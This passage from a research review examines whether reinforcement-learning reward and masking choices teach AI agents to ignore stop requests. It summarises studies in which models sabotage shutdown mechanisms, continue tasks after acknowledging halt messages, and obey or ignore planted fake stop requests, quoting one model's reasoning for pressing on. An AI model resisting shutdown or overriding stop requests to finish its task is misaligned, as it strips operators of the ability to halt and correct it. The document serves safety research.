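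Masking brought no lasting benefit either. When the models could write up to about 32,000 tokens, enough for most answers to finish, all three versions had the same accuracy on AIME 2024. In the similar run, training without masking shortened the average answer from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 with comparable accuracy. The developers therefore left masking out of their final method.

### Masking only some cut-off answers

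Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, tested partial masking on programming problems. Their trainer sets an answer's advantage to zero only if the answer reached the length limit, wasn't clearly incorrect and didn't end in a repetition. An answer counts as ending in a repetition if its last 128 tokens match the 128 before them. The trainer masks only a random share of the answers that qualify.

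More masking made the model's answers less varied and made them grow faster toward the length limit, though they grew about as quickly with 30 percent of the qualifying answers masked as with all of them masked. With heavy masking, performance reached its first peak sooner, but the peak was lower and a decline followed. Final performance was higher with partial masking than with no masking or complete masking.

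The complete method raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on the LiveCodeBench programming benchmark to 23.3 percent, compared with 20.4 for a version of DAPO and 19.3 for GRPO. It also changed the sampling temperature, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from masking. The growth in length is more relevant to interruptions, because the model reaches a limit more often when the penalty for reaching it is removed.

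### Two coding agents with opposite results

The evidence from agents is more contradictory. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), a coding agent built on Qwen3-32B, masks every episode that reaches the maximum context length, the step limit or a 20-minute time limit, which its developers call compact filtering. They report that in a comparison on the smaller Qwen3-14B, filtering prevented or delayed reward collapse during training. In a run with filtering, the agent also wrote less at each step but took more steps.

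Together AI's explanation is mainly that masking removes undeserved successes rather than unfair zeros. An agent may stumble on a correct patch early, fail to notice and spend the rest of the episode changing unrelated files. If the tests still pass when time runs out, the episode earns a reward of 1, and training reinforces the aimless work along with the repair. With such episodes masked, training reinforces only patches that the agent deliberately submits. The result is therefore weaker evidence about masking episodes that earned zero.

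*SWE-Master* tried the same strategy and got the opposite result. With zero reward and masking for episodes that hit a limit, the average reward fell continuously until training collapsed. Leaving those zero-reward episodes in the update had also led to collapse. *SWE-Master* attributes the different outcome to DeepSWE training on simpler tasks without prior fine-tuning, whereas its own agent had already learned from many long, successful episodes. It didn't test this explanation by varying one factor at a time.

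To fix this, they automatically submitted the agent's current work when it hit a limit and gave half the normal reward if the patch passed. Training was then stable, and the final agent resolved 61.4 percent of the issues in a standard benchmark, up from 57.8 percent before reinforcement learning.

Forced submission gives some credit for good work done before a cut-off. It would help an agent that obeyed a stop request one command before submitting. In the date repair, the agent has edited only one of the two files, so the tests would still fail and it would still earn zero. Even an agent with a complete patch would earn only 0.5 by stopping, compared with 1 for submitting.

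*SWE-Master* masks episodes in which a container fails to start because of faulty hardware or storage, excluding them from both the reward calculation and the update. The agent's behavior can't cause these failures, so masking them removes noise without removing a useful lesson. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* instead masks whole episodes in which the agent's code exceeds a 90-second limit. Because the agent wrote the slow code, masking these episodes removes a reason to write faster code.

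### Training on episodes that resemble use

In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, the blogger kalomaze objects to masking on principle, because users don't discard a model's overlong answers and a trainer that does so prepares the model for a situation it won't face. "Masking does not induce pressure," kalomaze writes. "It is the absence of pressure." On this view, developers who want shorter answers should reward them or keep cut-off answers in training as failures.

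The post also criticizes masking episodes after computing the group statistics, because the baseline then includes episodes that training otherwise ignores. The sum of +2 in the group of eight is an example of this bias.

The practical evidence in kalomaze's post is weaker. In Hugging Face's Open-R1 project, training with masking increased the reward while results on separate tests got worse. The Open-R1 team reported that larger batches fixed the problem. kalomaze sees no steady improvement with batch size in their graphs, but concedes that too many other factors differed to prove that masking was at fault. According to the verl library's documentation, which the post also quotes, most of the DAPO experiments, including the best one, ran without masking. The gain from 30 to 36 percent therefore doesn't show that masking still helps once a length penalty is in place.

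How the argument applies depends on the type of interruption. If power failures and broken containers are common on the training cluster but rare in deployment, masking the episodes they interrupt makes training more like deployment. Length limits apply in both training and deployment, so an agent has to learn to work within them. The Skywork results show what can happen when an agent doesn't learn this.

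In real use, operators will also sometimes need to stop an agent that is working well. Masking compliant episodes before the group comparison avoids an overall push toward ignoring stop requests, but it leaves the agent with only the compliance it learned elsewhere. To strengthen that compliance, the trainer would have to keep those episodes and give stopping a higher reward than the agent could expect from continuing.

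## What experiments show about trained models and stop requests

If rewarding only finished work teaches models to ignore stop requests, models with a lot of such training should sometimes carry on after being told to stop, and several do. But this behavior has other possible causes, and most experiments test models after training without showing how that training treated interrupted episodes.

### Models with unfinished tasks

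Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, gave thirteen language models a simple task in an environment that contained a shutdown mechanism. In more than 100,000 trials, several leading models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the mechanism to complete the task. Some did so up to 97 percent of the time, even when explicitly told not to.

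Rates of resistance to shutdown varied widely between models. In the first experiments, in 2025, OpenAI's o3 resisted in 79 of 100 runs that gave no instruction about shutdown, while Claude 4 Opus never resisted, with or without such an instruction. The instruction's wording and position also mattered. Models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than in the user's message. This is surprising because OpenAI trains its models to prioritize developers' instructions over users'.

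The team suggests that models may resist because they learned during training to get around obstacles to their objectives, because they acquired a preference for staying in operation, or because they are imitating characters from their training text. Resistance rose in every model tested when a prompt warned that the model would never run again, which supports the preference explanation. But the team adds that this prompt is particularly unrealistic and that models may have taken it for fiction.

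The first explanation is close to the zero-reward account. However, these experiments changed the prompts, not the training, so they can't show whether a reward for completion produced the behavior.

### Ambiguous instructions and an imagined grader

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation, which is that the user has asked the model both to finish a task and to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing, without saying clearly which matters more. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of mathematics problems, with all the answers due at the end. When it received the third problem, the model was also told that requesting the next one would shut it down.

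| What the user asked | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Also allow a shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Put allowing the shutdown before every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shut down only after submitting the answers | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 episodes. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, in 500 episodes each. A model that saved its answers before requesting the next problem counted as non-compliant, so the 7 percent figure doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the other 93 percent of shutdowns.

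Schlatter's team had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it. Google DeepMind tested those instructions in its own environment, where they worked less well than the wording in the table. The perfect scores therefore depend on particular phrasing, which the researchers don't claim would work everywhere.

A third explanation, raised in online discussion of the experiments, is that reasoning models act as if they were still in training and a hidden grader will score the finished task. On this account, when an instruction to stop conflicts with finishing, they often do what the imagined grader would reward. The person who suggested this wrote prompts in which allowing a shutdown earned the points instead. With the best of these prompts, adding the warning that the model would never run again didn't appreciably increase resistance.

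The zero-reward account predicts some of these results. An agent that has already submitted its answers loses no reward by shutting down, so training gives it no reason to resist. The reward also doesn't depend on what happens after the episode, so news of a replacement should make no difference. Gemini's written reasoning fits the account too, since whenever it failed to comply after the advance warning, it wrote that it needed to complete its main task or avoid losing its progress.

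The account does not predict the large effect of wording. In the derivation, the checker ignores every message, so training should reduce compliance with clear requests as much as with vague ones. The account also does not explain why resistance rose in the earlier experiments when models read that they would never run again. If rewards for completion contributed to the behavior, they probably created a default that a sufficiently clear instruction can override.

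Ambiguity and reward would then be parts of the same explanation, because training can influence how a model resolves an unclear instruction. A critic in the discussion of Google DeepMind's results similarly objected that the model may well recognize that avoiding shutdown would help it reach its goal, but give more weight to an explicit instruction. A team member replied that explaining the results requires only a narrow form of this reasoning, about finishing the current task, and not a general tendency toward self-preservation. The zero-reward derivation also supports only the narrow form.

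### Stop requests in recorded sessions

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested requests in more varied settings. They took recordings of agents at work, cut them at different points, inserted a stop request and recorded what a model did next. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' conversations with a coding agent). They planned 63,000 tests, covering seven models, six kinds of request and ten cut points. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the operator.

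The table gives the percentage of responses that did not comply, pooled across models.

| Request | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request to stop | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Emergency halt from a human overseer | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Production incident needs the resources | 0.7 | 6.1 | 2.4 |
| Scheduled shutdown | 1.0 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| Task cancelled, changes won't be used | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
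| 95 percent of the token budget used, stop now | 1.5 | 4.4 | 1.2 |

Cancelling the task produced the least resistance in all three settings. This makes sense if models continue because they expect someone to use or grade the result. An agent that had learned to ignore every stop message would resist cancellation as much as any other stop message.

Of the stop requests, the token-budget warning most resembles what coding agents encounter in training, where token limits reward them for finishing quickly. The model Kimi K3 responded to the warning by writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." Among non-compliant responses to the warning on SWE-bench, 14 percent treated it as a deadline, another 24 percent said the work was nearly finished, and about half gave no reason.

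Resistance was much more common in a smaller set of tests without the signature check. The rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 11.7 to 47.5 percent for Qwen 3.8 27B and from 0 to 23 percent for Claude Fable 5. In these tests, the token-budget warning produced the most resistance on both benchmarks, at 21 percent on SWE-bench and 31 percent on Terminal-Bench.

Some of that resistance may be sensible caution, because an attacker can plant a false stop request in a file that an agent reads. Biyani and colleagues tested this by planting 32 false requests for each model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the false ones, while Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none. Training a model to distrust instructions in its data could therefore make it less likely to comply with unsigned stop requests, regardless of the reward it got for finishing.

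In 61 percent of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the model confirmed the signature and still didn't stop, so caution can't explain all the resistance. Many of these responses look like confusion about the interface, though. In 18.5 percent of the SWE-chat responses with a labeled reason, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing the shutdown.

### Earlier and later requests

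In the derivation, the pressure against compliance is proportional to s, the agent's chance of success if it carries on. Agents should therefore resist more often late in a task if they are more likely to succeed by then. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3 percent in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2 percent in the last. Much of the increase came from DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose rate rose from 1.6 to 6.1 percent. No agent gave nearly finished work as its reason in the first three tenths, and most of the responses that gave this reason came in the last three.

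On Terminal-Bench, the rate peaked at 4.5 percent just after the middle and fell to 1.9 percent at the end. This is partly because models, mainly Qwen, were more likely to call a request suspicious when it came early. Without those responses, the rate rose from about 1.1 percent in the first tenth to 3.5 percent just after the middle and still fell to 1.6 percent in the last tenth. On SWE-chat, it stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 percent throughout.

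These curves are a weak test of the derivation, because position in a recording measures neither the work completed nor the chance of success. An agent may spend the last third of a session on a repair that will not work. A better test would run several copies of the agent from each cut, use their success rate to estimate s, and compare that estimate with how often the model ignored the request. Even a strong correlation would not establish the cause, since a model could have learned from human writing that people prefer to finish what they have nearly completed.

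### Noticing a request and obeying it

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, studied agents on a live task, a routine check of a server's disk, memory and processes. After the first or second command, the agent received a message to halt. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini finished the check in all 40 trials. Neither model mentioned the message when it appeared at the end of a command's output. They acknowledged it in all 20 trials where it appeared in the conversation itself, but still carried on. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80 percent of trials on the same task.

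Rewards for completion are a less likely cause here, because both GPT-4o models predate OpenAI's reasoning models and the large-scale training on checked outcomes that came with them. The reward rule also doesn't explain why GPT-4o-mini always withdrew when a notice at login asked automated agents to leave, since leaving before starting would earn zero, just like stopping halfway.

Munirathinam also tested a program outside the model that ended the session as soon as the halt message appeared. It stopped the session in all 120 trials across six models, compared with 23 percent when the models had to stop themselves. The stop was now a forced interruption that didn't depend on the model's training.

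### Behavior at different stages of training

Testing a model at successive stages of training can show when a tendency appears. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally underwent reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. At each stage it answered 76 prompts about situations such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behavior, and a second model judged whether each answer showed that kind of reasoning.

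The share of such answers was 25 percent after imitation and 38 percent after training on the answer pairs. During reinforcement learning it reached 46 percent at step 200, then fell to 12 percent in the final model. More than half of the increase came before reinforcement learning began, and with only 76 prompts, the further rise to 46 percent could be chance. The two judging models agreed on only 55 percent of answers at the peak and 88 percent at the end. In a larger model from the same family, the share fell from 36 percent after imitation to 22 percent at the end.

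Reinforcement learning on task outcomes doesn't always make a model more inclined to resist shutdown. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a checker for mathematics or code gives little direct incentive for self-preservation. This is consistent with the derivation, in which the pressure arises only in episodes where the agent loses a reward by stopping. The training recipe in *Olmo 3* (2025) already discarded equal-reward groups and left out the division by the standard deviation. But the checkpoints come from a single training run, so they can't show whether either choice mattered.

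### Training for neutrality about episode length

Other researchers have changed the reward itself. Thorstad discusses a method by Carissa Cullen and colleagues that aims to make agents neutral about how long they run. An agent should do as well as it can in whatever time it has, but show no tendency to extend or shorten that time. Its neutrality is the entropy of its choices between episode lengths:

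$$-\sum_{l} \Pr(L=l)\,\log_2 \Pr(L=l)$$

With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

The reward, called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories), applies to a series of attempts at the same task. If the agent collects something of value c on attempt i, it receives

$$\lambda^{\,n-\frac{i-1}{k}}\;\frac{c}{m}$$

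Here k is the number of lengths available, n is how many times the agent has already chosen its current length, and m is the most it could have collected at that length. λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

The fraction c/m lets the best short attempt earn as much as the best long one, even if the long one accomplishes more. The other factor encourages the agent to vary the episode length. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the long episode in eight of its ten attempts so far. On the next attempt, the factor is 0.73 for another long episode and 1.37 for a short one.

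Cullen and colleagues used an adapted version of RLOO, the leave-one-out method, to train Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 prompts, with 32 attempts at each. Each prompt offered a good and a bad way to use a short episode, and a good and a bad way to use a long one. They then tested the models on 500 new prompts of this type, and on 500 in which the model could give up some of its score to make an early shutdown less likely.

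| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing a long episode | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Share of available value collected at the chosen length | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

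The last two rows are more impressive because training included no choices about influencing a shutdown. But Llama overgeneralized and tended not to influence the shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every length.

These results show that a group-based method can weaken a model's preference for longer episodes when the reward no longer favors them. But the models chose between written options, and the researchers measured the probability of each choice. No agent received a request to stop while working. Neutrality about episode length also differs from obedience, because if complying with a typed request counted as choosing the shorter episode, a perfectly neutral agent would comply only half the time.

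### Refusals that can earn reward

In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train agents that could get the highest reward by stopping. Their method, MOSAIC, gives the agent a tool that ends the episode with a stated reason for refusing. The agent attempts each task four times, and another model compares the attempts in pairs, choosing the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt's reward is 1 for each comparison it wins and 0.5 for each tie, with smaller adjustments for format and length.

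Suppose one attempt refuses a malicious instruction while the other three follow it equally far. The refusal earns 3 and the others earn 1 each. Before the adjustments, GRPO therefore gives the refusal an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58, the same values as for a lone success among four attempts. If all four refuse equally well, the comparisons give no signal, and small differences in format or length can determine the advantages instead.

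The agents became better at deciding when to stop, rather than just stopping more often. On AgentHarm, a set of malicious tasks paired with harmless ones, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on malicious tasks rose from 74 to 87 percent and its harm score halved, while its refusal rate on harmless tasks rose only from 13 to 15 percent. Phi-4, which had been refusing too much, went from refusing 43 percent of harmless tasks to 19 percent, but its refusal rate on malicious tasks also fell, from 94 to 88 percent.

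GRPO can therefore reinforce ending an episode early if the reward function scores that ending as correct. But the agents learned to refuse harmful work, and the date repair that a person stops is harmless work the agent could complete.

### The missing comparison

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained the same language model several times while varying only the reward, masking or grouping of episodes that contain a stop request. Cullen and colleagues compared their language models before and after training, but not with models trained on a conventional reward. Studies of masking concern cut-off episodes instead. For example, *Search More, Think Less* (2026) trains search agents and excludes episodes that time out or reach the turn limit from both the advantage estimates and the updates.

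*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) contains the nearest controlled comparison. It changes an agent's goal so that the agent pursues its task as if it could reject a shutdown without penalty, but accepts any shutdown that comes. In a small grid environment with an off switch, agents with the transformed goal usually behaved as intended, while the alternatives almost never did. The language models in the study received the new goal only in a prompt, so their results don't show what models learn from rewards.

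Tests of finished models can't fill this gap. Qwen and Fable 5 differ in their pretraining text, instruction tuning, defenses against prompt injection and the tasks they were rewarded on, and any of these differences could change how often they stop. We also can't tell from DeepSeek's use of GRPO whether any training episodes contained a stop request, or how the checker scored those that did.

A direct experiment would train several copies of the same model on the same tasks, with stop requests arriving at random times that the agent can't influence. One run would give compliance zero reward, another would mask the compliant episodes before computing the group statistics, and a third would reward compliance. Researchers could then measure compliance on new tasks and with reworded stop requests. According to the derivation, the pressure against compliance in the zero-reward run should be strongest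 on tasks the agent usually completes. Masking should produce no average pressure in either direction.

The starting model should already ignore some requests, because a short run with a very obedient model could miss the effect.

A fourth run should contain no stop requests. If compliance fell in that run too, ordinary rewards for finishing tasks would be enough to weaken it, consistent with the idea of an imagined grader. If compliance fell only when training included stop requests and gave zero reward for obeying them, that would be direct evidence for the mechanism derived here.
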